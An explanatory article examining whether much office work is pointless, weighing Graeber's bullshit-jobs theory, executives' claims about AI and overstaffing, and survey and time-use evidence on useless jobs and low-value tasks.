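# Is much white-collar work unnecessary? What automation shows and what the critics reply

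## What does it mean to call office work unnecessary?

Knowledge work, such as analysis, writing, administration and management, is paid work whose main inputs and outputs are information. People have long complained that much of it does not need doing. The complaint took its present form in 2013, when David Graeber, an anthropologist at the London School of Economics, published a short essay in the magazine *Strike!*. Technology executives and investors have since made similar-sounding claims, usually while discussing how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment.

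People who call office work unnecessary do not all mean the same thing. One person means that a job does nothing for society, another that a firm could stop producing a certain report, and another that software could write the report. Some of these claims are about jobs and others are about tasks. A task is one piece of work with its own output, such as a monthly budget summary. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do.

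### Graeber's pointless jobs

*On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (Graeber, 2013) begins with the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that technology would allow a fifteen-hour working week by the end of the century. Graeber thought Keynes was right about the technology. Machines took over much of the work on farms and in factories, but people kept working long hours and administration grew. He cited figures showing that professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers rose from a quarter of American employment in 1910 to three quarters in 2000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the category includes nurses, teachers and waiters, whose work Graeber did not think pointless. His narrower targets were financial services, telemarketing, corporate law, human resources, public relations, and the administration of universities and hospitals.

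Graeber himself raised the objection that an anthropologist has no standing to say which jobs are necessary, and he conceded that social value has no objective measure. He therefore let workers judge their own jobs. His later book, *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), defines a pointless job as one "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious that even the employee cannot justify its existence". The full definition adds that the employee feels obliged to pretend otherwise.

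The book's model case is Kurt, who worked for a subcontractor of a subcontractor of a subcontractor of the German military. When a soldier moved to an office two rooms down the hall, the soldier had to fill in a form instead of carrying the computer there. Two firms approved the form, and Kurt drove a rental car between 100 and 500 kilometres to the barracks. He unplugged the computer, sealed it in a box, watched a man from another firm carry it to the new office, then unsealed it and plugged it in. Kurt estimated that each move took two people a combined six to ten hours of driving, about fifteen pages of paperwork and 400 euros. Graeber comments that nobody would miss the job. He is right, but somebody would still have to move the computer, so the waste was in the procedure around the task.

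Graeber sorted pointless jobs into five types:

- Flunkies make a superior look or feel important. A receptionist at a firm where the phone hardly rings is one.
- Goons pressure or mislead other people on an employer's behalf, and employers want them largely because rivals have them. Telemarketers and many corporate lawyers belong here.
- Duct tapers patch over faults that the organisation could fix at the source, like a clerk who retypes figures from one database into another because nobody has connected the two.
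- Box tickers allow an organisation to claim that it is doing something it is not doing. A care-home worker might record which activities the residents would enjoy, on forms that no one consults again.
- Taskmasters supervise people who need no supervision, or invent work for them. A hospital manager who devises new paperwork for nurses fits the type.

Graeber's list mixes two kinds of uselessness. Private value is what work is worth to the employer, and social value is what it is worth to everyone, including rivals and customers. A goon may be socially useless but worth a great deal to the employer, while a flunky may be worth nothing even to the employer. Graeber cared mostly about social value, but many of his readers have taken him to mean that firms employ people they don't need.

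In The Economist's *Bullshit jobs and the yoke of managerial feudalism*, an interview about the book, he also argued that workers' own reports probably understate how many jobs are pointless. He reasoned that if a seemingly pointless job serves a larger purpose, somebody will surely have told the person doing it, but that person will be the last to learn that their reports go unread or that the whole business is a scam. This assumes that someone in the organisation knows what each task is for and has a reason to say so. A clerk can spend years filing a form that matters only in a lawsuit, and the manager who introduced it may have left long ago.

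Graeber went further in the same interview and said that "maybe half" of all work is unnecessary. He started with pointless jobs, which he put at 37 to 40% based on opinion polls. He then added the useful labour that supports those jobs, such as cleaning the offices of a company that is really a tax dodge, and the pointless tasks that have crept into useful jobs. He gave no figures for either addition, so his estimate of half is a guess.

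### What people have said since

In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to Graeber's language, and the headlines made the resemblance seem closer. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out, Maybe They Weren’t Even...* reports the exchange with open irritation. Rowan Cheung, who founded an AI newsletter, was interviewing Altman at an OpenAI conference. Cheung said that a farmer fifty years ago would not have believed that the internet would create a billion jobs, and asked about the billion knowledge-work jobs that AI might threaten before new ones appear. Altman answered that the farmer would probably look at what he and Cheung did all day and say "that's not real work". Farmers keep people alive, he said, and to them a modern job would seem like "playing a game to fill your time". He added that people today might find the jobs of the future even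 less real than their own.

TechRadar's *Worried about AI taking your job?* describes the anger that followed and the comparison commentators drew with Graeber. The comparison is loose, because Graeber relies on people's judgments of their own jobs, while Altman imagines the judgment of an outsider from a harder life, who might say the same of a film editor or a tennis coach. Altman was also offering a kind of reassurance that ideas of real work shift and people keep finding things to do, though he said the thought made him more worried in some ways and less in others.

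The investor Marc Andreessen made a quite different claim on the podcast 20VC in March 2026. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) reports him as saying that essentially every large company is overstaffed, by at least 25%, in most cases by 50%, and in a lot of cases by 75%. These percentages are ambiguous, because "overstaffed by 75%" could mean that a company can lose 75 of every 100 employees, or that it has 75% more than it needs, in which case it can lose about 43. As support, the article cites the hiring spree after the start of the pandemic. Amazon, for example, doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021, but this shows a surplus only if the work did not grow too.

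Andreessen called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for cuts that companies had reason to make anyway. He said that until December 2025 it had not been good enough to do the jobs they were cutting, and he expects programmers who use AI to take on more work rather than lose their jobs. His remark about December will date quickly and doesn't settle what later systems can do, but it shows that someone can believe that companies are overstaffed without believing that AI has made their workers redundant.

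A third version came from inside the tech industry in August 2026, when the magazine *Noema* published Horwath's essay *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* Horwath is a director of AI operations, and he writes that his peers have begun to suspect their work is pointless. The essay's subtitle calls knowledge work "mostly pointless". He compares large organisations to Russian dolls, with roles that support roles that support further roles. He thinks people kept going because of "Workism", the journalist Derek Thompson's name for seeking in a career the meaning and community that earlier generations found in religion. In his account, workers are now losing even the satisfaction of making slide decks and strategies themselves, because AI agents write them.

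Despite his blunt headline, Horwath believes that the process of producing office work often matters, even though much of the output hardly does. He defends what he calls the "messy middle", the slow business of arguing, exploring and solving problems with colleagues, and cites the psychologist Teresa Amabile's research to argue that people do their most creative work when the work itself interests them. He warns that executives who want less collaboration and fewer people may dismantle what holds their organisations together. He also denies that AI explains the layoffs of 2026.

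Plunkett (2026), in *The Work Is The Work*, disputes that the output of office work is pointless. He argues that emails, talks and presentations are what employers pay office workers to produce. For example, a human resources officer who has to settle a dispute between two employees does the job by talking and writing to them. In his view, an officer who asks a chatbot how to do it has stopped doing the job, since anyone could have typed the question. Plunkett also claims that AI cannot do such work and never will. This claim is far riskier, and his main point does not depend on it, because the dispute would have needed settling even if an AI system settled it well.

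### Five claims that people run together

At least five separate claims are in play here:

1. The job is useless to society.
2. The task is useless to the employer.
3. The task is routine, meaning that it follows rules which somebody could write down in advance.
4. A machine can do the task.
5. The employer has too many people.

None of them implies the next. Work can be useless to society and still pay for itself. In one of the responses Graeber collected, an Australian tax litigator wrote, "I contribute nothing to this world". The litigator's clients would presumably disagree, since winning a case leaves them with more money and the treasury with less. An employer who dropped such work because it has no social value would lose money.

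A task can also be useless to the employer without being routine. Horwath mentions slide decks for projects that will never launch. Making a good one takes judgement about the audience and the argument that nobody could reduce to rules, but the company gets nothing from it. People probably make the opposite mistake more often, calling a task pointless because it is dull. Payroll is some of the most rule-bound work in an office, but the staff would notice within a day if it stopped.

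Even routine work can be hard to automate. Kurt followed a fixed procedure at every step, but somebody had to drive to the barracks and unplug a computer. Inside an office, the obstacle is more often a rule about who must act. If a named officer has to approve every payment above 10,000 euros, software can instantly compare the sum with the limit, but it cannot give the required approval.

Automating office tasks does not necessarily make any of the staff surplus. Suppose that ten people each spend four hours of a forty-hour week writing up notes, and an AI system takes over all of it. The firm saves forty hours a week, the equivalent of one full-time job, but each of the ten still has thirty-six hours of other work. Their jobs are bundles of tasks that stay together because splitting them between workers, or between a worker and a machine, is costly. Exposure, the share of a job's tasks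 that an AI system could do or speed up, is therefore not a forecast of job loss.

An employer can have too many people without any of the other claims being true. A firm with twelve accountants and enough work for eight has four too many, even if every account they prepare is useful and no machine could prepare it. Andreessen's complaint about overhiring is this kind of claim.

### Two tests and a report that nobody reads

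An organisation can partly test whether a task is necessary by stopping it, replacing it with nothing, and seeing whether anything that matters gets worse. This removal test resembles a thought experiment by Graeber, who asked what would happen if a whole occupation vanished. He wrote that losing nurses or refuse collectors would be an immediate catastrophe, but that it is not clear how humanity would suffer without lobbyists, actuaries or telemarketers. An organisation doesn't have to imagine the result, because it can suspend one task at a time.

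A worker's absence can do no harm even when the job is necessary. Graeber retells the story of Joaquin Garcia, an engineer at the water board of Cadiz. According to Spanish press reports, he drew a salary for at least six years without working, though sources close to him denied that he never came in. Nobody noticed his absence until 2010, when he was due a medal for long service. By Garcia's account, managers who disliked his politics had already stopped giving him anything to do. His absence therefore did no harm, but this doesn't show that a city can do without someone to monitor its water treatment plant.

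Suppose a project coordinator spends 45 minutes every Friday writing a one-page status report on what the team has finished, what is late and what comes next, and emails it to fourteen people. Nobody ever replies. With a manager's agreement, the coordinator stops sending the report and doesn't replace it with a meeting or message.

Suppose an office tests whether a weekly project report is necessary by no longer producing it. If a year passes and no one asks for the report, duplicates a colleague's work or is surprised by a delay, it was very likely useless. If a designer in another department rings in the second week to ask whether the prototype is ready, having skimmed the report every Friday for that one line, it had a coordination function, which is to help several people fit their work together. The report may instead have had an accountability function, which is to make an identifiable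 person answerable for a decision or result. That might not show until the seventh month, when the project runs over budget and a director wants to know who was aware of the delay, and when. The old reports would have supplied a name and a date. A three-month trial would have missed this, so the trial has to last long enough to catch the kind of event that the task exists for.

A report can have some use and still not be worth writing. One that takes 45 minutes a week takes 36 hours over a 48-week year. If those hours are worth more to the organisation than the report is, writing it is a low-value task. Calling a task low-value is a weaker claim than calling it useless, and much easier to prove.

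The automation test, by contrast, is to let a machine do the task and see whether the result is as good and whether a person is still needed. Suppose the coordinator gives an AI system access to the team's task list and messages, and it drafts the page in seconds, as clearly as the coordinator did. If the designer only wanted the line about the prototype, nobody needs to touch the draft. If the director wants someone to answer for it, a person still has to read, correct and sign it, which might take ten minutes. The coordinator also used to go round on Thursdays asking what was late, and some colleagues admitted to delays only because somebody asked. A draft built from the task list would leave those delays out unless the AI system asked too and got equally candid answers.

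If nobody needed the report in the first place, the automated version will be just as good but still pointless, and it will take so little work to produce that no one will have much reason to cancel it. The coordinator saves at most 45 minutes, less than 2% of a forty-hour week.

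## How many workers say their own jobs are useless?

Graeber's estimate that 37 to 40% of jobs are pointless rests on two opinion polls. YouGov (2015) asked working adults in Britain whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world; 37% said no, half said yes, and 13% were unsure. YouGov ran the poll to find out how many workers agreed with Graeber, after someone put up signs with lines from his 2013 essay where London commuters would see them. The 40% came from a poll of Dutch workers by Schouten & Nelissen, a human resources firm whose polling method remains unclear.

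Academics later used larger surveys that already contained a similar question. The economists Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used the International Social Survey Programme, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, used the European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewers conduct in people's homes. The sociologist Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, used the American Working Conditions Survey, which panel members fill in online.

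Two British surveys have since repeated earlier questions. YouGov's *Overall, one third of Britons say their job is not making a...* reports a 2024 rerun of the original poll. In *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, Zhou, Davies and colleagues used the European survey's wording in the UK's Skills and Employment Survey 2024.

| Source | Who answered | Question or statement | Answers that count as useless | Share |
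|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Working adults, Britain, 2015 | Is your job making a meaningful contribution to the world? | No | 37% |
| Dur and van Lent | More than 27,000 workers, 37 countries, 2015 | "My job is useful to society" | Disagree or strongly disagree | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784 employees, 28 EU countries, 2015 | "You have the feeling of doing useful work" | Rarely or never | 4.8% |
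| Walo | 1,811 workers, United States, 2015 | How often work gives a feeling of "making a positive impact" on community and society, and of "doing useful work" | Rarely or never | 19% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,465 workers, UK, 2023–24 | "You have the feeling of doing useful work" | Rarely or never | 5% |
| YouGov | 5,889 workers, Britain, 2024 | As in 2015 | No | 33% |

### Why the figure moves between 5% and 37%

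National differences explain little of the variation between surveys. In 2015 the British figure was 37% in YouGov's poll, 10% in the survey that Dur and van Lent used, and 5.6% in the European survey, where Soffia and colleagues grouped the UK with Ireland. The British results for 2024 are just as far apart, at 33% and 5%. Differences in sampling may explain some of this sixfold gap, but hardly all of it.

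YouGov's question was the most demanding because it asked about a contribution to the world. A garden centre's bookkeeper may be sure that the owner needs the work and still hesitate to say that it contributes to the world. Soffia and colleagues object that a job can be useful to customers, a neighbourhood or a family without having so wide an effect.

Their own question has the opposite weakness, because it leaves open who benefits. Even the tax litigator who told Graeber they contributed nothing to the world could truthfully answer "always", because the clients benefit. Soffia and colleagues think "useful" captures Graeber's meaning well. It does for a receptionist whose phone never rings, but "useful to society" is closer for work that has private value but no social value.

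Walo's questions also mention society, and Dur suggests in Love's *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?* that this may have set a higher standard than the European question. It is hard to tell how much higher, because the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* gives 19% as the figure for the question about community and society in one place and for both questions together in another.

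Even estimates from the same survey depend on which statement researchers use. Fabian Dekker also used the European survey but chose the statement "I doubt the importance of my work", and put the British share at 9%. Soffia and colleagues note that people can think their role is useful and still doubt that they are very important compared with the rest of their team.

The answer options can change the figure as much as the question's wording does. Among Dur and van Lent's respondents, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and adding them to those who disagreed would raise the share from 8% to 25%. In the 2024 British survey, about a fifth of workers felt they did useful work "sometimes", and Zhou and colleagues did not count them as having meaningless work. Excluding them is reasonable when testing Graeber's definition, which requires a job to be completely pointless, but it can hide a lot of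 wasted time. When YouGov let British workers choose between degrees of meaning, 26% said their job lacked meaning, but only 9% chose "not meaningful at all".

People may also be less willing to tell an interviewer in their home that their work is useless than to say so in an online survey, though none of these studies isolates the effect. Differences in wording don't always produce a large gap. Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless* reports that 24% of 480 Americans answered no to YouGov's question, not far from Walo's 19%.

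Dur and van Lent's 8%, with another 17% undecided, is the best single estimate of how many workers think their jobs are socially useless. YouGov's 37% includes many people who would not call their work important but might easily defend it as useful in smaller ways.

Graeber's larger figures have the same problem. In his book, though not in his interview with The Economist, he supposed that 37% of the remaining jobs were useful labour in support of pointless ones. He concluded that "slightly over 50 percent" of all labour was pointless, although his figures give 60%. Soffia and colleagues reply that this breaks his own rule that workers know best. By that rule, cleaners who think it pointless to clean the offices of a tax dodge are already in the original 37%, and those who think their work worthwhile should count as useful.

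### Testing Graeber's other predictions

Soffia and colleagues argue that wording cannot explain changes over time or differences between groups when everybody answers the same question, so they tested several of Graeber's other predictions. The first was his claim that pointless jobs were multiplying quickly. The share of European employees who rarely or never felt useful fell from about 7% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. (The article's text gives 7.8% for 2005, but the counts in its table give 7.2%.) Dur and van Lent's longer series shows no clear trend. The share was 6% in 1989, 10% in 1997, 6% in 2005 and 8% in 2015.

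Newer surveys do not suggest a surge either. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, the latest wave of the survey that Soffia and colleagues used, 85% of workers found their work useful always or most of the time. At most 15% therefore answered "rarely" or "never", and probably far fewer, since "sometimes" was also an option. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports similar Statistics Canada data, in which more than four in five Canadian workers felt useful most of the time. According to GESIS's *ISSP 2025*, preliminary data from the next wave of the survey that Dur and van Lent used should appear in April 2027. So far, Graeber's prediction of rapid growth has fared worse than the rest of his theory.

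Graeber also expected pointless jobs to be concentrated in finance, law, marketing and administration, and to be rare among manual workers. In the European data for 2015, the order was nearly the reverse. The share of workers who rarely or never felt useful was 15.2% among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport, 11.8% among assemblers, 9.7% among refuse collectors and other elementary workers, and 8.1% among cleaners. It was only 1.9% among business and administration professionals and 1.3% among legal, social and cultural professionals. Graeber was right that few teachers would feel this way (1.7%), and partly right about sales workers, whose share was above average at 7.7%. The share was far below half in every occupation.

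These categories are too broad to settle the matter. Graeber's main legal example was the corporate lawyer, but "legal, social and cultural professionals" also includes artists and writers, whose work he admired. The 4.9% for financial services is also hard to interpret, because that category contains one employee in seven and, judging by its industry codes, includes property and business services as well as banks.

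Graeber also thought that student debt pushed young graduates into pointless jobs, but the share of employees who felt their jobs were useless fell from 8.9% among those with only primary schooling to 3.6% among those with post-secondary education. Among British workers under 30, the share was 14.6% for non-graduates and 7.2% for graduates. This makes it unlikely that graduates hold most of the pointless jobs. A proper test of the debt theory would compare graduates with and without student debt.

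Graeber's claim that useless work harms people had the strongest support. British workers who felt their jobs were useless averaged 49.3 on the World Health Organization's wellbeing index, which runs from 0 to 100, against 64.5 for the rest. Soffia and colleagues acknowledge that low mood might make people underrate their work. Dur and van Lent found a similar pattern in job satisfaction. Among workers who care about being useful to society, those who thought their job useless scored 0.45 standard deviations lower, about the same gap as that associated with job insecurity. Higher pay did not seem to make up for the difference.

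### Can bad management make useful work feel useless?

If labourers and cleaners are the most likely to feel that their jobs are useless, the feeling may have little to do with the work's value. Soffia and colleagues instead explain it with Karl Marx's concept of alienation. Alienated workers have so little control over their work that they cannot develop or express their abilities in it, even when other people badly need the product. An assembler who fits the same part all day, and whose boss ignores every suggestion, may stop believing that the work matters.

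Soffia and colleagues correlated the feeling of doing useful work with nearly 60 features of people's jobs. Only 13 correlations reached 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The strongest, at 0.32, were with having a respectful boss and being able to apply one's own ideas. The correlation with having enough time to do the job was 0.29. Most of the others concerned support from managers or colleagues and a say in decisions. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2024 British survey. Among workers with strong managerial support, 44% always felt useful, compared with 19% of those with little support. Pay made hardly any difference.

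These correlations are moderate, and the causation could partly run in the other direction. Someone with nothing to do at work has little chance to apply their own ideas, and their boss has little to praise. Since about 95% of employees felt useful at least sometimes, the correlations also mostly reflect differences between people who answered "always" and people who answered "sometimes" or "most of the time", and are less informative about the few who felt useless. Soffia and colleagues also did not measure what any job was worth, so their conclusion that bad management keeps people from seeing the value of their work assumes that the work has value.

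Dur and van Lent had found no relationship, across 14 countries, between the average quality of management in manufacturing and the share of manufacturing workers who called their jobs useless. Soffia and colleagues answer that a national average is a poor substitute for knowing how a particular person's boss behaves. This is a fair objection, because every country has good and bad bosses.

Dur and van Lent also considered other causes. Strict laws against dismissal had no visible effect. The share of workers who called their jobs useless rose slightly in downturns, when firms may keep staff they don't currently need, but the relationship was weak. The occupations with the highest shares fell mainly into two groups. Among assemblers, machine operators and labourers, the share was close to 14%, which fits the theory of alienation. It was above 14% among finance managers, insurance representatives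 and professionals in sales, marketing and public relations, and Dur and van Lent suggest that some of their work may do harm. Economists were also among the top twenty occupations.

Finance and marketing look much worse in Dur and van Lent's data than in Soffia and colleagues', and a likely reason is that the survey questions were worded differently. People who sell investments may feel useful to their employer and clients but doubt that their work benefits society. If so, the wording of a question can change which occupations appear useless, and the European ranking is weaker evidence against Graeber than Soffia and colleagues suppose.

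### Walo's result for finance, sales and management

Walo asked whether working conditions could explain the whole pattern. At first sight, his American data resemble the European data. *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory* (Dolan, 2023) reports that the share of workers who felt their jobs were useless ranged from 4.6% in education and library jobs to 31.7% in transportation and material moving, which includes drivers and warehouse workers.

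Walo then used regression to compare workers with equally routine tasks, equal autonomy and equally good management. Among them, those in sales and in business and finance were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless. The University of Zurich reports that managers were 1.9 times as likely to do so, and office assistants 1.6 times.

An invented example shows how drivers can call their jobs useless more often than finance staff overall, but less often when both have equally good or bad managers. Suppose that 80% of drivers have bad managers, but only 20% of finance staff do. Among drivers, 30% of the badly managed and 5% of the well managed call their jobs useless, while in finance the figures are 40% and 10%. The overall rate is then 25% for drivers and 16% for finance staff. Soffia and colleagues ranked occupations without adjusting for such differences, which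 may be another reason why their results differ from Walo's.

Love reports that law was the only one of Graeber's suspect occupations in which people were not more likely to call their jobs useless. That result may not hold for corporate lawyers, since a category for legal occupations mixes them with public defenders. Walo may also have had too few legal workers to detect a difference, because his 1,811 respondents worked in 21 types of job, an average of 86 in each. He tested only flunkies, goons and taskmasters, the three of Graeber's types that he could link to particular occupations. Duct tapers and box tickers, who probably matter most to the debate about office automation, could work in almost any occupation.

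Walo found that private-sector workers were more likely than public-sector workers to see their jobs as useless. Dur and van Lent found the same, with shares of 11% in the private sector and 3% in the public sector. However, teachers, health workers, police officers and firefighters keep the public figure low, and government clerks were close to the overall average.

### What workers can know about their own jobs

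None of these researchers measured whether a job was actually useful. Dur and van Lent say they cannot tell whether society is wasting labour on a large scale, and Walo told Dolan that his article cannot prove that any type of work is useless.

Workers know things that outsiders don't, such as whether the phone rings and how many hours they spend pretending to be busy. They are less reliable judges of whether their work is useful when its effect appears somewhere else or when it prevents something from happening. An employee who checks expense claims and never finds a false one cannot tell whether the checks are pointless or are the reason nobody cheats.

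People also have reasons to defend their jobs. In the 2015 wave of Dur and van Lent's survey, 77% of workers said it was important to have a job that is useful to society, so most would find it painful to admit that theirs is useless. Some may leave such jobs instead. Older workers were much less likely to call their jobs useless, and Dur and van Lent suggest that young people may change jobs until they find meaningful work, while older people in useless jobs may retire early. If the employer then hires someone who minds less, the job still exists but is no longer reported as useless in surveys.

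Graeber thought that losing refuse collectors would be an immediate catastrophe, yet the European group that includes them was about seven times as likely to feel useless as the group that includes lawyers. If workers judge their own jobs reliably, he is badly wrong about which jobs are pointless. If alienation distorts their judgments, he could still be right about that, but he can't treat the 37% as a count of pointless jobs.

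A question about a whole job also can't show which tasks are useless. A nurse who spends an hour a day on forms that nobody reads may still feel useful most of the time, so these surveys would count the job as useful. The survey in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) instead has workers rate statements about single tasks, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change".

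## How much of the working week goes to routine or low-value tasks?

Researchers have to look at hours or tasks to find useless work inside useful jobs. Software companies, consultancies and universities have all tried this, and the best-known figures fall between 40% and 60% of working time. None of these figures comes from stopping the work to see what happens, and most count every meeting and message as time lost, yet people often quote them as estimates of waste. None of these groups has measured how many hours go to routine tasks, either.

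### What Microsoft's software records

Microsoft's *Will AI Fix Work?*, the 2023 edition of its Work Trend Index, is the usual source for the split between communicating and creating. Microsoft logged what people did in its office applications on weekdays over 28 days ending in March 2023. Communication took 57% of the recorded time (23% in Teams meetings, 19% in Teams chat and 15% in email), and what Microsoft calls creation took the other 43% (18% in Excel, 10% in Word, 8% in PowerPoint and 7% in OneNote).

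Logs have an advantage over surveys because they don't depend on anyone's memory. However, the 57% is a share of active time in Microsoft's applications, so it leaves out corridor conversations, time spent reading a printed contract and a programmer's work in a code editor. Microsoft's other figures suggest that the logged time is well short of a full week. Meetings take up 23% of the average user's logged time, and the quarter of users with the most meetings spend 7.5 hours a week in them. The average user presumably spends less, but even 7.5 hours would imply a logged week of only 33 hours. The average also includes frontline workers, and Microsoft says that email and meetings take up more of a knowledge worker's week.

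Microsoft sorted the time by application, which is a poor guide to its value. Under this method, a chat in which two engineers settle a difficult design counts as communication, and an afternoon spent adjusting slides for a cancelled project counts as creation. Microsoft also sells AI assistants, which its report presents as relief from the "digital debt" of messages and meetings. This commercial interest may help explain why the report treats communication as a burden, though it doesn't make the logs wrong.

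The latest edition, Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), covers what people ask Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to help with, and has no new split between communication and creation. In a sample from one week of February 2026, 49% of conversations supported analysis, problem-solving and similar thinking, 19% working with other people, 17% producing output and 15% finding information. These shares could be quite different from how people spend their day. In the accompanying survey, which included only workers who already used AI, 66% said it had let them spend more time on "high-value work".

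Microsoft's *Breaking down the infinite workday*, which uses data up to February 2025, reports that a meeting, email or notification interrupts employees every two minutes during working hours, and 275 times over a full day. According to its note on method, both figures cover only the fifth of users who receive the most messages and invitations. The note also shows that Microsoft counted messages when they arrived, so one that someone reads an hour later still counts as an interruption.

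Microsoft says that the average worker receives 117 emails and 153 Teams messages a day. That total of 270 is almost as many as the busiest fifth supposedly receive, so either the averages also come from heavy users or the figures are inconsistent. Message counts are also a poor measure of lost time, because people skim most of those emails in under a minute, and one of them may contain the answer they need to continue working.

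### "Work about work"

Asana, which sells project management software, reports that knowledge workers spend 60% of their time on "work about work". Its *Why work about work is bad* defines this as activities that take time away from meaningful work, such as talking about work, searching for information, juggling changing priorities, switching between apps and chasing colleagues for updates.

The figure comes from surveys that Asana commissioned and helped to design. For the 2019 edition, Sapio Research questioned 10,223 knowledge workers in the UK, the US, Japan, Germany, Australia and New Zealand. For a later edition, GWI questioned 10,624 workers in October 2021.

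The problem is mostly the definition. If communicating about work counts by definition as time taken from meaningful work, no answer to the survey could show that a conversation was worth having. New Business, which covered the launch of the index, described the same 60% as time spent on "coordination", a more neutral term. Asana contrasts this time with the skilled work people were hired to do, but a project manager's skilled work is largely managing priorities and finding out what is late.

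In Asana's breakdown, the average knowledge worker spends 103 hours a year in unnecessary meetings, 209 hours on duplicated work and 352 hours talking about work. That makes 664 hours, or 35% of a 1,920-hour year (48 weeks of 40 hours). The rest of the 60%, nearly 490 hours, presumably goes to searching for information, switching between apps and chasing updates. Only the unnecessary meetings and duplicated work sound like waste, and they total 312 hours, or 16% of the year. Even this may be too high, since some duplication is deliberate, as when a second person recounts the cash.

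Deloitte, which advises companies on how to organise work, asked about value more directly. In its 2025 survey, reported in *Reclaiming organizational capacity*, respondents said they spent 41% of their daily time on work that doesn't contribute to the value their organisation creates. This avoids Asana's assumption about communication, but it requires workers to know which of their tasks create value. Many apparently don't, since only 46% of respondents to Asana's survey were clear on how their work adds value to the company.

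Cross (2017) says in *Reducing Collaborative Overload* that most knowledge workers and leaders spend at least 85% of their time on email, in meetings and on the phone. Some of this communication is productive work, such as a lawyer advising a client by phone. Counting all of it as overhead would leave at most six hours of a forty-hour week for productive work. Cross does think people have too much of this work, but he also says that closer collaboration helps companies serve demanding clients.

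### Going through the day one activity at a time

A more careful method is to take people through a particular day. In *How does working from home during COVID-19 affect what managers do?*, Teodorovicz, Sadun and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,192 knowledge workers, recruited through a paid online panel in August 2019 and August 2020. Each participant chose the most typical of their last five working days and entered what they had done, with start and end times, from a list of 22 activities. Going through the day in order helps people remember it and tends to give better answers than asking for a percentage, though they still forget things.

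The researchers sorted work into email and social media, interactive work such as meetings and calls, thinking or writing alone, and everything else. Time spent in any of these categories isn't necessarily wasted, especially since 82% of the participants supervised at least one other person and coordinating people is much of a manager's job.

The diaries also show why more meetings don't necessarily mean more waste. Between the two surveys, as offices closed for the pandemic, managers' interactive work rose by about 12 minutes a day, although the evidence for this is weak. The change was about 34 minutes larger in big firms than in smaller ones. Teodorovicz and colleagues think managers were making up for the unplanned conversations they used to have in the office. If so, part of the increase was existing coordination that had moved into meetings a calendar could record.

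Estimates of the time spent in meetings also depend on whether researchers count meetings or hours. *Collaborating During Coronavirus* (DeFilippis, Impink and colleagues, 2020) used email and meeting records from a large sample of workers. It found that the number of meetings rose after lockdowns began, but people's total daily time in meetings fell by 11.5%, so a company that counted only invitations would have wrongly concluded that meetings were taking up more time.

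How people behave in meetings can help distinguish the useful ones from the rest. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why does remote working lead to unproductive meetings?* describes the school's study of more than 1,000 workers at Vitality, an insurance and wellness group, run with Vitality's own research institute. The researchers classed a meeting as low-quality if participants did something else during it, had a clash with another meeting or task, or attended with someone in a similar role. In most departments, people were spending more hours in low-quality meetings by December 2021 than in June 2020. These signs are sensible but fallible, because a useful meeting can still waste some participants' time. For example, a finance officer may answer emails for fifty minutes because she is needed only for the ten minutes spent on the budget.

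In 2013, Julian Birkinshaw and Jordan Cohen had 45 knowledge workers open their calendars at a typical day from the previous week and list six to ten things they had done. An interviewer then asked how long each activity took, who was involved, why they did it and how much it mattered. The participants rated 43% of their 329 activities as discretionary or unimportant. London Business School's *Remote working*, which names no outside sponsor, reports these results alongside those of a repeat study with 40 people in May 2020.

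This figure is a share of activities, not hours, so a ten-minute call counts as much as a two-hour workshop. "Discretionary" is much milder than "useless". Helping a new colleague understand a contract is usually discretionary, but a firm would soon suffer if everyone stopped doing such things.

In the 2020 repeat, the share fell from 43% to 22%. Some of this drop was probably real, because managers spent less time in large meetings with their peers. But people without staff to manage were doing much the same work as before, and they called only 13% of their desk work discretionary or unimportant, down from 40% in 2013. The share they found tiresome fell from 50% to 16%. London Business School suggests that people with less direction from above took more ownership of their work and then justified it to themselves. The samples were small, so differences between the participants may also have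 contributed. Still, the share of work that people rate as unimportant is a shaky measure of waste if it can fall by two thirds while the work stays much the same.

Birkinshaw and Cohen also tried to remove low-value work. Fifteen executives scored each task on its value to the firm, how easily they could drop it, how much they personally gained from it, and how easily they could delegate it. They then dropped, delegated or restructured the low-scoring tasks. Eickelberg (2013), in *Make Time for the Work That Matters (Digest Summary)*, reports that the executives freed an average of 20% of their time, or about eight hours a week.

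This is better evidence than a survey because people changed what they did. However, the 20% includes both tasks that were dropped and tasks that were handed to someone else. An executive who gives the expense forms to an assistant gains an hour, and the change may be worthwhile because the assistant's hour usually costs the company less, but somebody still has to fill in the forms. Eickelberg also notes that staff at small firms often have nobody to delegate to, and doubts that they could save as much.

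### Which tasks feel pointless?

Time categories show little about value, so some researchers have asked workers about individual tasks. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (June 2026), Davide Ghia and three colleagues applied Graeber's idea of pointless jobs to tasks. Italy's Ministry of University and Research partly funded the work, and one of the four works at Nokia Bell Labs, a corporate research laboratory.

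They started with O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks, and selected tasks that people do mainly on a computer. They then recruited American workers online and asked which tasks they knew well, keeping only tasks that at least three people knew very well. This left 202 workers and 171 tasks from 22 occupations. The workers gave 620 ratings, an average of three per worker and between three and four per task.

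Participants rated each task on five statements, using a five-point scale:

- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
- It doesn't contribute to their organisation's goals.
- They would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field.
- They do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

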